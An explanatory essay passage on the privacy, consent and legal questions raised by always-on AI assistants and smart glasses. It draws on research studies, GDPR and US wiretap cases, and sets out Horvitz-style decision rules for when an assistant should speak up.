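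After training, the best model could take a clip and pick out another clip by the same wearer 81% of the time, compared with 0.6% by chance. It could also find the wearer in footage from someone else's camera about half the time, so a stranger with access to security cameras might be able to see who made an anonymous recording. Xu and colleagues found that routines could also identify the students they studied. A simple model given 50 days of data from each student in each year matched 46% of further days to the right one out of 705 possibilities.

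So far, software seems considerably better at identifying whose data it has than at working out how that person feels. That offers some reassurance to people who worry about an assistant reading their mood, but not to those relying on a company to have removed their names from the data. Wrong inferences can also cause harm. If an assistant wrongly infers that its owner is depressed, it may start treating them differently, and the owner can't easily correct the mistake if they never learn of it.

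### Records of a person's morals

Philosophers have pointed out that a very personalised assistant would also need to know its user's moral values. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) discusses proposed software, which other writers call artificial moral advisors, for matching choices to those values. The software could ask about the values in surveys, or infer them from the user's choices or from how the user compares with everyone else. The result might be a detailed model of the user's moral psychology, including patterns that the user isn't aware of.

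O'Neill and colleagues argue that this moral data is unusually sensitive. People regard morality as central to who they are, and psychologists have found that people are less tolerant of moral disagreement than of other kinds. Many outsiders would also like to see the data, and some would think they had a right to. A landlord might want to know whether a prospective tenant respects property, and someone engaged might want to know whether their fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is fine. Divorce lawyers, employers, police forces and blackmailers would also have uses for it. Until now, other people could learn about a person's morals only in fragments, through what the person chose to say, how they behaved, and rumour, but a moral advisor would collect those fragments in one place.

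Behaviour is poor evidence of values. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of Flora, who cares about animals but visits a grandmother who has lovingly prepared chicken. If Flora eats it out of affection for her grandmother, software might record that she is indifferent to animals. This makes the data less reliable but no less dangerous, because a landlord or an employer would see only the software's conclusion.

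Lapses, unlike values, can also be identified with little inference. An always-on assistant with access to email and a calendar could hold a record of its owner calling in sick and then going to a concert, even if nobody designed it as a moral advisor. Such a record is sensitive because it may be stored alongside the owner's sincere messages about honesty at work, and hardly anyone would look good in that comparison.

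This suggests that how an advisor learns a user's values matters a great deal. A list of principles that the user has written down resembles a statement of political or religious views, which many countries already protect. A record of how often the user breaks those principles is much more useful to a blackmailer, and an advisor would also need it to point out the user's hypocrisy. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that, until technical, social and legal protections are much better, people have reason to be wary of highly personalised moral advice.

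### People who never chose the assistant

Bystanders deserve separate treatment because, unlike the owner, they give up privacy for someone else's benefit. They usually can't see or correct what the assistant stores, and they can't switch it off. Inferences about them are probably also less accurate, as the assistant may have data from only one evening, which is too little to show what they are normally like.

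Continuous data collection can reveal information about people who are never within range of a microphone. Muse can store the dietary restrictions of its owner's friends, as Meta's dinner-party example showed. Students in Xu and colleagues' study installed an app that scanned for nearby Bluetooth devices and counted other people's devices as a rough measure of each student's social life. Anyone who walked past with a phone could therefore have contributed to an estimate of a stranger's depression. O'Neill and colleagues add that once software has found patterns linking moral views to other traits, it can make predictions about people who have never used it, which others can use to discriminate against them.

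Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* describes an imaginary user called Layla, who argues with a relative one evening. The next morning, her assistant asks how she feels after the "heated discussion" and offers to order her favourite lunch. Layla is annoyed because she doesn't remember leaving the microphone on. Her relative has a stronger complaint, because the assistant recorded them too, and they probably don't know the recording exists and get no benefit from it.

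According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, only 5.8% of published work in the area deals with inferring people's attributes from indirect evidence, and much of that work concerns older technology. Meanwhile, Gao and colleagues cite a forecast that annual shipments of smart glasses without displays will roughly double between 2026 and 2030. We can say what is wrong with some of these recordings even before asking whether bystanders can meaningfully consent or what recording law requires.

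### A dinner, a pendant and a gift

A woman invites friends to dinner and mentions that she has started pottery lessons. One guest wears a pendant that records conversations for his assistant. A few weeks later, just before her birthday, the assistant suggests that he buy her a set of pottery tools.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information is private or public only relative to a setting, and that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's boss. Describing a flow requires naming five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality or a legal duty).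 Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

The clay tools involve several flows:

| | The host talks to her guests | The pendant sends a recording | The assistant suggests a gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The host | The guest, through his pendant | The assistant |
| Recipient | Her guests | The company that runs the assistant | The guest |
| Subject | The host | Everyone at the table | The host |
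| Type of information | News about her life | Everything anyone said, word for word | A conclusion about what she would like |
| Transmission principle | Friends' discretion | Terms of service that the guest accepted | The assistant's estimate of what is helpful |

The suggestion is nearly innocent by itself, though the host might find it creepy. The guest had already heard about the pottery, and a friend with a better memory would have had the same idea. The recording, however, breaks the norms of a dinner among friends because it gives a company access to the conversation. What happens to the friends' words then depends on a contract that most of them have never seen, rather than on one another's discretion.

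Nissenbaum treats breaking a norm as a strong but not decisive objection to a new practice. A defender can argue that the practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did. That argument might succeed if the guest had a failing memory and needed the pendant to keep up with his friends. It is much weaker if the only benefit is better presents and people choose their words carefully all evening as a result.

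The older and more familiar view is that people have privacy to the extent that they control who gets information about them. The pendant as described is objectionable on both views, since the host had no say over the recording. But the two views lead to different judgments if the details change.

Suppose the guest asks at the door whether anyone minds, and everyone says no. On the control view, that resolves the problem, provided that they felt free to refuse. Under contextual integrity, one can still ask whether a company's transcript belongs at a dinner among friends. Or suppose the host talks about her sister's divorce. The sister lost control of that information when the host shared it, so it is hard to explain on the control view why the pendant adds a different kind of harm. Contextual integrity can explain this, because close friends may share family news in confidence and the recording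 takes the news out of that confidence.

Contextual integrity seems right about the sister, as ordinary conversation would be impossible if people needed permission from everyone they mentioned. The view of privacy as control is more practical, because it identifies things a person can do, such as deleting the transcript. Contextual integrity is also less helpful where norms are still forming. If enough people wear pendants to dinner, being recorded may become normal, and we would then have to ask Nissenbaum's further question of whether the practice serves the setting's purposes.

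Inference makes the case harder for both. Imagine that the host never mentioned pottery, but at different points in a long evening she turned down the wine, said she had gone off coffee, and asked another couple how they had found their nursery. No guest connected these remarks, but the assistant did, and it suggests a baby blanket. The host told her friends each of those things, but she told nobody that she was pregnant. The assistant inferred this from the transcript rather than receiving it from anyone. An analysis of flows gives grounds to object when the assistant passes the conclusion to the guest, because it is a new type of information about the host's health. It offers less guidance about the weeks when the assistant only held the conclusion in memory.

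### Would local processing, deletion or encryption help?

Companies often respond to privacy concerns by limiting access to the data. For example, the assistant could process recordings on the owner's device instead of a company's servers, delete them quickly, or encrypt them.

If a recording is processed locally and never leaves the device, no employee or contractor can listen to it on a company's servers. Privacy International points out that Amazon used to employ people to listen to conversations with Alexa, and that it now processes all Alexa+ requests on its own servers. Smart glasses can't yet do all their processing locally. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* that models which interpret video and speech together need more computing power than the glasses have, so they still need the cloud. The glasses typically do light processing,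 such as listening for a wake word, and send more demanding work to the cloud.

How well deletion protects privacy depends on what is deleted. An assistant can erase the audio of the dinner within a minute and keep the transcript, or erase the transcript and keep a note that the host is probably pregnant. The note is the most sensitive record and takes up the least space. Xu and colleagues released only daily summaries of their data, under controlled access, because raw locations can disclose who someone is. But their own test had shown how much such summaries reveal about whose routine they describe. Strict deletion would limit some inferences if it also covered summaries and conclusions. Ji and colleagues' system, for example, needed data from at least 50 days earlier to detect a change in depression. But an assistant that kept so little would be much less useful to its owner.

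Encryption, which Weiser also proposed, keeps outsiders from reading the data, but the assistant itself needs the content in some usable form. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method for protecting the visual data that smart glasses send out for processing, and warns that such protection doesn't replace visible recording indicators, consent, retention limits or controls on what the system outputs.

With all of these protections, the guest's assistant would run entirely on his phone, delete the audio within the hour and encrypt everything else. No employee, hacker or advertiser would learn what anyone said at dinner. But the assistant would still infer that the host is pregnant and tell the guest to buy a baby blanket. The host may care more about the guest finding out than about the company finding out, because only the guest knows her.

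An assistant can also reveal a conclusion without stating it. If it books a restaurant for the host's birthday and asks for a menu without soft cheese or raw fish, the restaurant can make the same guess. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for this kind of leak. A language model sees only a message that an assistant has sent on someone's behalf and gets up to three guesses at the private fact behind it. Naming the request itself, such as a particular meal or a lift, doesn't count, because the private fact is the reason for the request. Encryption doesn't prevent this leak, because the restaurant has to be able to read the message.

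Protecting the host would require limits on what the assistant infers and how it uses those inferences. Its designers could stop it from drawing conclusions about the health of anyone except its owner, or from using remarks made at a private dinner in messages to other people. Such rules are harder to write than a deletion schedule, and harder for outsiders to check if all the processing happens on the guest's phone. They would also have to let the assistant notice that the host likes pottery but not that she has gone off coffee, even though both remarks seem harmless when she makes them.

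## Can people consent to monitoring they are meant not to notice?

Consent can make the difference between a house guest and an intruder, so companies can answer many worries about always-on assistants by pointing out that the owner agreed. But consent only has this effect under certain conditions, and passive data collection makes all of them harder to meet.

### What valid consent requires

In medical ethics and law, consent usually requires that a person receive the relevant information, understand it, choose freely, be competent to decide, and be able to change their mind later. Suppose a man buys a mattress pad that sends data about his sleep to his assistant and accepts the terms on the evening it arrives.

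The company can disclose that the pad records movement and breathing, but it can't easily disclose what the assistant will infer, because that depends on which other accounts he connects and on what later models can do. An accurate disclosure can also leave out what matters most. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a California lawsuit by a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. She heard that the call "will be recorded", but argues that she couldn't have known that a separate AI company was receiving her words and using them to improve its own models.

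People have to pay attention to permissions to understand them, and they rarely do. *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022) cites earlier research in which only 17% of smartphone users paid attention to the permissions they had to review before installing an app.

Nobody forces the man to use his pad, but anyone who shares the bed has less choice, as does an employee whose manager brings an AI notetaker to meetings. Other people agree because they think refusing is pointless. One participant in Malkin and colleagues' study said "everybody's recording everything". Resignation like this is poor evidence that someone accepts the terms.

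The man is presumably competent to consent on the first evening, but the pad may still be recording in ten years. He can unplug it at any time if he remembers it is there. Even if he does, the assistant may keep what it has already inferred. Privacy International asks whether an assistant simply forgets once its user revokes access.

Giving consent and keeping it up to date both take attention, which unobtrusive design is meant to save. Ewa Luger and Tom Rodden took up this conflict in *An Informed View on Consent for UbiComp* (2013), arguing that designers should treat consent as ongoing while people use a system, rather than as a single act at the start. In *An emerging tool kit for attaining informed consent in UbiComp* (2014), Moran, Luger and Rodden called existing consent methods "outdated and inappropriate" for ubiquitous computing.

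People can probably consent to monitoring they don't notice, but only if something else limits it or brings it back to their attention. A patient's consent to an operation remains valid while they are under anaesthetic and notice nothing. But an operation has a defined scope and lasts a few hours, and afterwards the patient wakes up and can ask what the surgeon did. Data collection by an always-on assistant has no natural end, and its scope grows with every connected account and every improvement in the model.

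### Not knowing, forgetting and not foreseeing

Some people never knew about the monitoring. *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) reports on a proposed class action alleging that Meta's glasses recorded conversations when the wearer hadn't said "Hey Meta". Meta says it has resolved the issue. If the allegations are true, the wearers had consented to recording on command but not to these recordings, so reminding them of the original terms wouldn't have helped.

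Other people know they are being monitored but forget. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes a call in which colleagues kept talking after a Ms Waninger had left. An AI meeting assistant, Fireflies.ai, kept transcribing and later sent her the transcript, in which someone hoped that a replacement candidate would be "a relatively strapping young man". She is now suing for sex discrimination. Presumably someone on the call had agreed to use the assistant and then forgotten it was there. It is hard to feel sorry for the speaker, but the same lapse could just as easily have exposed a colleague's illness.

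Forgetting about monitoring doesn't obviously cancel consent to it, since a promise still binds someone who has forgotten making it. But consent to monitoring should last only as long as the person wants it to, and people can't decide to stop monitoring they have forgotten about. One of the students in the French flat, for example, forgot about the cameras.

Unforeseen inferences are a problem for consent even when people remember everything they agreed to. Suppose an update in the pad's fourth year lets the assistant estimate its owner's risk of dementia from his sleep data. London and colleagues expect assistants for older adults to produce new information of this kind, such as how fast a user's abilities will decline. Nobody could have told the man about this inference on the first evening. He may have accepted a clause that allowed any inference, but that doesn't show he was willing to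 have this one made. The company would have to ask him again or not make the inference.

### Standing consent

Standing consent is permission given once that covers later collection or action until the person withdraws it. People rely on it constantly, for example when they give a cleaner a key. This works because they know roughly what the cleaner will do, would probably notice if something went missing, and can ask for the key back. The owner of an always-on assistant often knows less about what it does with their data and is less likely to notice a problem.

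Standing consent still has value because it lets people decide once and then stop thinking about it, which some people want. One of Malkin and colleagues' participants thought that buying such a device and having it at home was "almost like implicit consent". American courts can also give great weight to an agreement made at sign-up. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*, a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Meta secretly captured Facebook users' voiceprints, because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he opened his account, though he may well not have had his voice in mind at the time.

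The obvious improvement is a narrower permission. The man could agree only to let the assistant use his sleep data to set his alarm, and only for six months. Privacy International goes further and asks for "minimal and momentary access", with no button that accepts everything. But an assistant needs many permissions, and the narrower they are, the more often it has to ask.

### Asking at the moment of use

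Smartphones have largely moved from asking for permission at installation to asking when an app first tries to use something, such as the user's location. Malkin and colleagues tested whether asking at first use could work for a voice assistant that listens to every conversation and makes suggestions. They simulated the assistant because no such device was on sale.

Twenty-three pairs of people who already knew each other, mostly couples and relatives, were recruited through Craigslist advertisements. Each pair joined a video call and talked about cooking dinner, their weekend plans and a holiday, while a researcher played the assistant. If someone wondered whether it was warm in Hawaii, a bell might ring and a request might appear on the shared screen for the weather app to use the word "Hawaii". If they said "allow", the researcher put up a forecast, which took 5 to 25 seconds.

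Every pair tried three versions of the assistant. For the first five minutes, it asked for permission each time an app tried to use something they had said. They then spent ten minutes with each of the other two versions, in random order. One let them set rules, such as always allowing the weather app to use locations. The other asked once or twice about each app and then behaved as though it had learned their preferences. In each session, the researchers also inserted a request from an app unrelated to the conversation, such as a bedtime-story app.

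The participants approved most requests. Malkin and colleagues don't give an exact rate because they considered the study too small for statistics. People who refused usually just didn't want the help, such as directions to places they already knew how to reach. Participants allowed fewer than a quarter of the irrelevant apps' requests, and did so mainly because they weren't paying attention or had got used to saying yes.

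All participants agreed that the first version asked too often. One said, "That's going to get on people's nerves, okay?" A slight majority preferred learned permissions to rules. Those who preferred rules liked being in control, but nearly half of all participants found the rules confusing. Some couldn't tell whether "always allow" applied to the app or to the words they had just said, and one assumed that the permission would reset after a day. Most also found it tiring to choose among four options at every request.

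Participants could ask to see and change the decisions the assistant had made for them. Only a minority did, mostly out of curiosity, and many later said they had forgotten they could. Yet when the researchers described another version, which would approve everything automatically and let people check afterwards, most preferred it to any version they had tried. Malkin and colleagues expect this version to protect privacy poorly because so few people would check.

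Each pair used the simulated assistant for only 25 minutes in all. Months of requests would probably dull people's attention further, which makes the careless approvals more worrying. The general public might also be less relaxed than the participants, who were willing to let strangers record them and many of whom already owned smart speakers.

The permissions also offered limited protection, because in the researchers' intended design the assistant hears everything and the user decides only which snippets its apps may send elsewhere. Saying "deny" would keep "Hawaii" from the weather service but not from the assistant. Participants seemed to sense this. When the researchers described reading out a credit card number near the device, only one person thought the permissions would be enough protection. Others would have left the room or unplugged the device.

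Once a microphone has picked up a remark, it is too late to ask for consent to pick it up. Malkin and colleagues therefore recommend that people switch on continuous listening for particular conversations or short periods. Their reason is that most participants were uncomfortable with constant listening, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that it generally didn't bother people. The recommendation is still sensible, but a device that follows it is no longer always on, and five participants said they would forget to switch the listening off.

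### How often should an assistant ask?

People who are frequently asked for permission learn to press "allow" without reading, an effect known as consent fatigue, but asking rarely leaves permissions in force that people no longer want.

An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to avoid both problems. Suppose that an event that would change an owner's mind about a given source of data, such as a new relationship, a new job or a new feature of the assistant, happens at random about twice a year. If the assistant asks about each source once a year, and a permission stays wrong until the next request, that permission will be out of date 57% of the time. Asking every month reduces this to 8%, but only if the owner thinks about every request, and an assistant with 20 connected accounts and sensors would make 240 requests a year.

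A periodic reminder could cover everything at once. Malkin and colleagues mention a weekly review of all requests but didn't test it, and the neglect of their review feature suggests that people might ignore it. A list of approved requests is also dull. People might take more interest in a monthly list of what the assistant had concluded about them, with the data behind each conclusion. This would remind owners of the monitoring and show them inferences they hadn't foreseen, though some would find the list disturbing and others would soon ignore it.

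Asking for consent again when something changes probably makes more sense than asking on a fixed schedule. The assistant could ask before it collects a new type of data, sends data to a new company or starts making a new kind of inference, since earlier consent is least reliable at those points. However, the company decides what counts as a change, and it has an incentive to define change narrowly.

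### Letting software answer

If people can't keep answering permission requests, software could learn to answer for them, as in one version of the simulated assistant. But it would be learning from ambiguous answers. Someone who refuses to share their location because they already know the way may not consider it private, and Malkin and colleagues warn that software could easily misread the refusal.

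Correctly guessing that a neighbour would lend you their car doesn't give you permission to take it, and the same is true of guessing that someone would agree to be monitored. If the software applies a rule its owner chose and understood, the owner has consented, and the software only spares them from repeating themselves. But if it predicts what the owner would say, they have at most consented to having it guess. Many cases will fall in between. If an owner forbids recording at work, for instance, the software has to decide whether the rule covers a drink with a colleague.

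Mistakenly refusing a request for data does less harm than mistakenly approving one, because a refusal only deprives the owner of a suggestion, while shared data may be impossible to get back. Software could therefore refuse requests on its own, approve them only under explicit rules, and refer the rest to the owner. If the assistant's maker also makes this software, however, the company is in effect asking itself for permission. An outside provider would avoid this conflict, but Malkin and colleagues ask who that would be and why users should trust it.

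### Owners in cognitive decline

Some of the people who might benefit most from an always-on assistant are losing the ability to consent to it. London and colleagues point out that mild cognitive impairment can affect how well someone recognises and sets goals, so it may make them less able to decide whether to be monitored, as well as to remember what they decided.

Competence varies from one decision to another, so a diagnosis is no reason to stop asking people what monitoring they accept. Someone who can't follow an explanation of how an assistant combines sleep data with bank records may still be able to say that they don't want a microphone in the bathroom.

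Suppose a woman with early memory problems sets up an assistant to record her conversations with doctors and friends because she expects her memory to get worse. This is unusually good standing consent, because she has foreseen the time when she can no longer renew it. Advance instructions about medical treatment work similarly. But two years later she might find the device frightening and keep trying to unplug it. It seems right to stop recording then, even though her earlier self might have disagreed and she may lose some independence as a result. A friend or relative she chose at the start could help work out whether she objects to the recording or only to, say, the blinking light.

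The assistant may also be the first to detect her decline. This inference would be extremely sensitive, and also evidence that her consent is becoming less reliable. If the company used it to offer her more help, the company would have little excuse for not also using it to check whether she still wanted her data collected.

London and colleagues argue that a system with such intimate access should act as a fiduciary, obliged, like a trustee, to serve the user's interests. This duty can protect people who can't supervise the assistant themselves, so less would depend on their consent. It would also restrict how the company could make money. However, London and colleagues deal only with people who buy and run their own assistants, and leave the case of adult children who install one for a parent to later work. A duty to the owner would also do little for friends who appear in the recordings.

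### People who never signed up

Some of Malkin and colleagues' participants thought of bystanders without being prompted. One imagined planning a funeral with somebody who didn't want the assistant to hear what they shared. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* recommends telling everyone in a meeting about an AI notetaker and getting their express consent. That is practical when a few people are in a room or on a call, though a junior employee may not feel free to object.

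They also need a way to act on an objection. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* explains that some notetakers let every participant pause or stop the transcription, while others leave the settings to the host or subscriber. If only the host or subscriber has control, other participants who change their minds partway through have to interrupt the meeting and ask for the transcription to be stopped.

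If one person refuses to be recorded, the whole conversation generally has to go unrecorded, because a recording of the others will often reveal what that person said. This gives everyone a veto, which is awkward if the wearer needs the recording because of a failing memory. A device that kept only its owner's voice might be a compromise. More than half of Malkin and colleagues' pairs asked for some kind of voice recognition, mostly to control who could use the assistant. But the device would still have to process a stranger's voice enough to tell that it isn't the owner's.

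Asking everyone for consent is impossible on a busy street. Langheinrich suggested that devices announce what they collect. This would help someone deciding whether to enter a shop, but a passer-by has usually been filmed before they can look anything up. Several lawsuits now concern such people. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that a group of plaintiffs, which accuses Meta of secretly storing private videos from its glasses to train AI, has added claims for bystanders who never agreed to be recorded. Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* reports similar claims about biometric data from home-security cameras. For people on the street, limits on what a device may record, keep and infer are more realistic than consent.

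### European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, sets conditions for consent much like those of medical ethics. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can also argue, for example, that it needs the data to fulfil a contract with the user, or that it has a legitimate interest that the user's interests don't override. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health data, which a company often needs explicit consent to use. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this extra protection also covers data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly, which could matter a great deal for an assistant that infers depression from sleep data.

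Under the principle of purpose limitation, companies must collect data for specific, stated purposes and may not then use the data for incompatible ones. This part of the law bears most directly on unforeseen inferences. The maker of a sleep-tracking pad would have trouble justifying a dementia estimate that its customers hadn't agreed to. A company that gave its purpose as "personal assistance" could try to justify almost any use of the data, although a regulator might well reject such a vague purpose.

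The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals' purely personal or household activities. A man who wears a recording pendant to a friend's dinner may therefore be exempt, but the company that processes the recording isn't. The exemption has limits for individuals too. After attacks on his home, a Czech man named František Ryneš put up a camera that also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. In 2014 the Court of Justice decided, under an earlier law with the same exemption, that this wasn't a purely household activity. Filming the street all day with glasses seems similar to what Ryneš did, though a court might treat a short video of friends differently.

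A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before anyone stores or reads information on a person's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. This is why websites show cookie banners. The rule protects the device's user, so it does little for a guest whose voice is recorded on someone else's device.

The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, but they had not taken effect by early December 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed on their position in October, but negotiations with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has its own. Its members have much to settle, since *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses over 1,000 proposed amendments. Parliament did approve changes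 to a different law, the AI Act, in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

One aim of the Omnibus is to reduce consent fatigue. The member states want to clarify further situations in which companies could use cookies and similar trackers without consent, including when the trackers are necessary to provide a service, measure audiences or keep a device secure. Fewer trivial questions might leave people with more attention for important ones. But almost any data could improve an always-on assistant's service, so how much it could collect without consent would depend heavily on the meaning of "necessary". The member states also support letting companies process some sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with added safeguards, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports.

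### American recording law

In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to record a conversation if one party consents, and that party can be the person wearing the device. California and some other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. A wearer who secretly records a private dinner might therefore break the law in one state but not in another.

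Bleicher and Landis describe a current case about Granola, an AI notetaker. Many notetakers join a video meeting as an extra participant, which everyone can see. Granola takes the sound directly from the user's computer, and its *The AI Notepad for back-to-back meetings* advertises notes "Without a meeting bot". The plaintiff argues that people who don't know a notetaker is present can't consent to it. Granola can post a message in the meeting's chat or put a watermark on the user's video, but according to the complaint, the user has to turn these notices on. The complaint also alleges that, on some subscription plans, Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Other participants can't opt out if they have no account.

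Under federal law, the user's own consent would normally be enough. Consent does not protect someone who intercepts a conversation in order to commit a separate crime or tort (a civil wrong), and the plaintiff argues that this exception applies because Granola allegedly violated Californian and other laws. *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, suggests that this argument may fail, which would leave the plaintiff relying on California's laws despite living in Florida. In January 2026, a court in Illinois dismissed a claim, brought under the federal law alone, about AI transcription of calls to dental clinics (Holland & Knight, 2026).

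A related case against the notetaker Otter.ai has got further. The plaintiffs had no Otter accounts but attended meetings that it transcribed. In August 2026 the judge found it plausible that recording, transcribing and keeping their private conversations without consent had injured them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She let the main federal and Californian claims continue, along with one under an Illinois law on biometric data, but hasn't decided whether Otter broke any of these laws. One of the surviving claims treats Otter as a third party eavesdropping on the meeting. Otter could instead be seen as the user's tool, like a tape recorder, but unlike a tape recorder's manufacturer, Otter receives the recordings.

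People may also struggle to show that monitoring harmed them if they couldn't see what it collected. Bleicher and Landis describe a lawsuit against Google for turning on AI features by default in its email, chat and video-call services. The court dismissed the complaint in July 2026, partly because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that the AI had accessed. The plaintiffs have since filed a new version.

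## How does an assistant decide when to speak up?

An assistant that has permission to collect data and offer help must still decide, many times a day, when to do so. Researchers still build on a rule from Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz tested his ideas at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that ran alongside the company's email software. LookOut learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Whenever someone opened a message, it estimated from the text how likely they were to want their calendar. It then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

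### Weighing benefit against cost

At any moment the user either wants help or doesn't, and the assistant either acts or stays silent. Horvitz assigns a value to each of the four combinations. The sums are simpler if doing nothing counts as zero. Let b be the benefit of help that the user wants, c the cost of help that they don't want, and p the probability that they want it. The expected value of acting, meaning its average result over many similar occasions, is then

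pb − (1 − p)c

Acting beats doing nothing when this is above zero, which is the case when

p > c / (b + c)

Silence is set at zero, and b measures how much better off someone is with the help than without it. Any harm from staying silent is therefore counted in b, so b is large if someone would miss a flight without a reminder.

Suppose an assistant thinks its user may have forgotten a dentist's appointment. A reminder does 6 units of good if they have forgotten and 2 units of harm, through annoyance, if they haven't. The assistant should remind them if the chance that they have forgotten is above 2/8, or 0.25, even if they have probably remembered. Now suppose that it could instead email the dentist to say the user will be late. This also does 6 units of good if the user wants it, but an unwanted email does 30 units of harm, because the assistant can't take it back. The threshold rises to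 30/36, or 0.83. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of harm to benefit affects the threshold.

The values also change with the situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, and that staying silent does more harm when they are in a hurry and need help. If the user is giving a presentation and the harm of an unwanted reminder is 10 instead of 2, the assistant's threshold for speaking up rises from 0.25 to 0.63.

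### Asking or waiting

Horvitz adds the option of asking first. If a question costs k, and the assistant then helps only if the answer is yes, the expected value of asking is pb − k. Asking therefore beats silence when p is above k/b, and acting without asking beats asking when p is above 1 − k/c. With k = 1, the two examples come out as follows:

| | Reminder (b = 6, c = 2) | Email (b = 6, c = 30) |
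|---|---|---|
| Act rather than stay silent, if asking isn't possible | above 0.25 | above 0.83 |
| Ask rather than stay silent | above 0.17 | above 0.17 |
| Act rather than ask | above 0.50 | above 0.97 |

Asking first is much more useful for the email than for the reminder. At a probability of 0.5, sending the email without asking has an expected value of −12, while asking has an expected value of 2. For the reminder, asking isn't worthwhile at any probability once the penalty for a question reaches 1.5, and "Do you want a reminder about the dentist?" interrupts someone almost as much as the reminder would. The calculations also depend on people reading the question before they answer it, which they may stop doing if the assistant asks too often.

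The assistant can also wait. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer messages before they were ready to schedule anything, so LookOut waited longer to make an offer when the message was longer. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, extends Horvitz's rule to a series of decisions, in which an assistant that stays silent can still speak later. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the person giving the presentation has forgotten the dentist appointment. Reminding them immediately is worth 1.2 on average, which is better than never reminding them. But if the presentation ends in ten minutes and the appointment is two hours away, waiting is worth 3.6.

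Tang and colleagues also have the assistant first rule out any action that the user hasn't authorised or that carries too high a risk of severe harm, and compare only the remaining options. If lack of permission were just another factor to weigh, a large enough benefit could outweigh it. For example, an assistant that overestimated the benefit of the email at 600 would calculate a threshold of about 0.05 and send it on a slight suspicion.

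### Why frequent checks produce false alarms

An always-on assistant repeatedly decides whether to speak up, and most of the time its user doesn't need help. Even an assistant that seems accurate can therefore give mostly useless prompts. Suppose it checks 200 times a day and its user needs help on 5 of those occasions. If it detects 90% of the needs and wrongly detects one in 5% of the other checks, it would give 4.5 useful prompts a day and 9.75 useless ones, so only 32% would be useful.

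Whether 32% is good enough depends on b and c. If all the prompts were reminders with the values above, they would do 27 units of good and 19.5 of harm over the day. If they were emails, the harm would be 292.5. More checks make things worse unless they also find more needs. With 400 checks and the same 5 needs, only 19% of the prompts would be useful, and even the reminders would do more harm than good.

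For 80% of the prompts to be useful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%, or roughly one false alarm in every 170 checks when the user doesn't need help. An assistant can reach that rate by requiring more evidence before it speaks, but it will then usually miss more real needs. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), a test of assistants that watch live video, found that two models trained to take the initiative had become too quiet, missing 79% and 100% of the moments when they should have warned of an accident.

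Single scores are misleading because an assistant has to balance false alarms against missed needs. In the example with 200 checks, an assistant that never spoke would be right 97.5% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of false interventions per hour. *Omni-Life* (2026), another video test, counts unwanted responses per minute during periods when the assistant should be quiet, and includes 110 videos in which it should say nothing at all.

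An assistant that speaks often can also seem better than it is. *Speak When You See It* (2026) re-examines a published result for the model Doubao-Seed-1.8, which had a response rate of 87.9% but a false-alarm rate of 79.8%. A policy that decided when to speak from the time alone would have scored about six points higher on response rate with as many false alarms, so watching the video does not seem to have improved the model's timing.

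### ProAgent

Most assistants based on language models judge directly whether a situation calls for help, without calculating b, c and p separately. Researchers train or instruct a model to make this judgment, and often add filters to catch its mistakes. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built such a system for smart glasses connected to a phone and a server.

ProAgent's motion sensor, location tracking and microphone run all the time because they use little power. The camera takes a picture once a minute by default, and every five seconds when the wearer is moving or near a place like a shop or a station. A fairly small vision-language model (a language model that also processes images) receives the pictures, the other sensor data, recent suggestions and notes on the wearer's preferences, such as "I am price-sensitive". The model writes a short description of the scene, then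 decides whether the wearer needs help. If so, it chooses tools, such as a bus timetable or a price comparison, and drafts a suggestion.

At one picture every five seconds, ProAgent may check whether to speak up 720 times an hour. A 5% false-alarm rate would mean 36 false alarms an hour, though many would be the same mistake repeated. To reduce these, one filter blocks suggestions when the view is changing quickly, since the wearer is probably just walking past, and another blocks suggestions that resemble recent ones.

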